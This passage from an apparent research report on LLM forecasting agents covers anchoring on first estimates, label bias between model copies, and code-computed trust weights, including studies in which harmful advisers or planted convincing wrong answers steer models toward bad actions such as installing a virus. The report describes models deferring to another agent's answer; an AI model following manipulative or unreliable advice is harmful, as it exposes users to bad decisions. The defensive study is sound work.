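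The models were worse at learning from ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best opening move cost slightly more but showed how well a partner performed, which led to better decisions later. Sol chose it every time, Sonnet once and Haiku never. Seven of these scenarios also had a version in which the model could buy the information as an explicit audit, and Sonnet bought it all seven times.

An agent that uses forecasts can more easily learn how reliable they are, because if it reroutes a shipment to avoid a predicted strike, it will still find out whether the strike happened. But it can only evaluate forecasts it has asked for, so if it consults only its favorite forecaster, it won't learn whether the others have improved.

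### Estimating first and hiding labels

Other studies support having the agent make its own estimate before it sees any forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* found that most models given market prices generally forecast close to those prices, although their forecasts tended to be less certain than the market's. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on whether companies would mention certain words in earnings calls. Telling the model to treat the market price as a baseline to be evaluated improved its calibration, and then combining its forecast with the price improved the predictions further.

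Showing the model its own first estimate again is a poor way to prevent over-reliance, because the model then sticks to its answer for a reason unrelated to the evidence. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma switched after opposing advice 39% of the time when it could see its first answer, compared with 85% when it couldn't. Seeing the answer also made it overconfident by 21 percentage points when it got no advice. The agent should store its first estimate outside the prompt and let code combine it with the forecasts.

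Hiding who gave each answer can also remove a model's bias toward another agent's answer. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had copies of one model answer a question, see another copy's answer next to their own, and answer again. Because both answers came from the same model, neither deserved more weight on average. Yet on one test of general knowledge, when the answers differed, Qwen2.5 32B adopted the other copy's answer 61 percentage points more often than it kept its own. The gap fell to 2 points when the researchers removed the labels showing whose answer was whose.

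Treating forecasters equally doesn't by itself make the answers more accurate, and it would be wrong when their track records differ. The agent can hide the forecasters' names from the model that reads their explanations and still use each forecaster's record in the code that sets the weights. Reducing the explanations to lists of claims would also limit the effect of their length.

### Calculating the weights in code

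Robinson and colleagues built a safeguard that keeps the adviser's words away from the model that chooses an action. In separate prompts, a model identifies the action that the adviser recommends, rates that action without seeing the adviser's argument, and chooses its own action without any advice. Code then updates a trust score for the adviser and picks between the two actions. They compared this with a simple warning that the advice might be manipulative. The percentages here are approximate, based on the average changes they report:

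| Tasks solved | Harmful adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 31% | 91% |
| Warning in the prompt | 49% | 75% |
| Trust score in code | 67% | 74% |

The code nearly restored the 71% success rate the models had without advice, but it lost most of the benefit of a helpful adviser. By these averages, it raises the overall success rate only if more than about a third of advisers are harmful. It could still be worthwhile with a smaller share of harmful advisers if following bad advice does especially serious harm, such as installing a virus.

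The formula helps explain the loss. When the model and the adviser choose different actions, the code follows the adviser only if the trust score is higher than the model's usual success rate without advice. If trust starts at 0.5 and the model usually succeeds 70% of the time, the code follows the adviser's first recommendation only if the model rates it above about 0.89. The average rating for helpful advice was 0.54, so on tasks with a single decision the code would reject much of the good advice.

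An agent can lose less good advice if it learns from outcomes. Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, record whether each adviser's past answers were right, use that record to estimate how reliable it is on the current kind of question, and give less attention to unreliable advisers. Their system also decides whether to use advice at all. It does so if

T × (ρ − κ) > (1 − T) × δ

where T is the estimated reliability of the best adviser, κ is the model's accuracy on its own, ρ is its accuracy with reliable advice, and δ is how much unreliable advice lowers its accuracy. If κ is 0.70, ρ is 0.90 and δ is 0.15, the model should use advice when T is above 0.43.

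They tested this by replacing some of the advice with convincing wrong answers. On the harder of two groups of tasks, Qwen3-14B had these results:

| Share of advice replaced | None | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without advice | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy when reading all advice | 69.8% | 60.4% | 50.6% |
| Accuracy with BaRe-Mem | 76.1% | 71.6% | 68.6% |
| How often BaRe-Mem used advice | 90% | 76% | 21% |

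Unlike the trust score, this method helped with both good and bad advice, although the two studies used different tasks and models. It adjusts the model's attention, which requires access to the model's internals. An agent that uses a commercial model doesn't have that access, but it can still calculate weights for numerical forecasts.

Code should calculate the probability and also choose the action. In 24 of their scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities implied by the evidence. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. For the port, code can compare the cost of rerouting with 60,000 × p so that the language model doesn't have to.

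Code is no better than its formula, however. An agent that treats correlated forecasts as independent will make the same mistake every time.

### Limiting the effect of one forecast

In the AIA test, a model gave outliers too much weight, so it makes sense to limit how far one forecast can move a decision. But the evidence for any particular limit is indirect, and a fixed cap would reduce the influence of an extreme forecast even when it is right.

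A better safeguard is to repeat the calculation, leaving out one forecaster at a time. If C gave 0.001 instead of 0.60, the pooled probability of a strike would be 0.16 with C and 0.88 without it, assuming a correlation of 0.5. The decision would then depend on C, so the agent should read C's source before acting.

This test can also find less obvious cases. With the original forecasts and an even chance that the record applies, mixing the pooled 0.88 with the base rate gave 0.54, just enough to justify rerouting. Without A, the result is 0.49, which is too low. If there is time, the agent should look more closely at A's evidence or pay for a check on the strike itself. At 0.54, a perfect check is worth about 13,800.

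### Logging decisions and checks

Feng and colleagues found clear gains after recording the outcomes of about 170 questions, less than 1% of the total. A forecasting agent will usually need more outcomes, because luck affects forecast scores more than quiz scores.

For every decision, the agent should log its first estimate, the corrected forecasts, the pooled probability and the final probability. Once enough disputes have ended, it can compare the Brier scores of the pooled and final probabilities. If the final probabilities score worse, the language model's adjustments are reducing accuracy, and the agent should stop using them.

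The agent should also log the price of each check and what it would have done without the check. Suppose it bought 50 checks at 1,000 each and only two changed its decision. If both changes were right and together saved 60,000, the checks saved more than the 50,000 spent on them.
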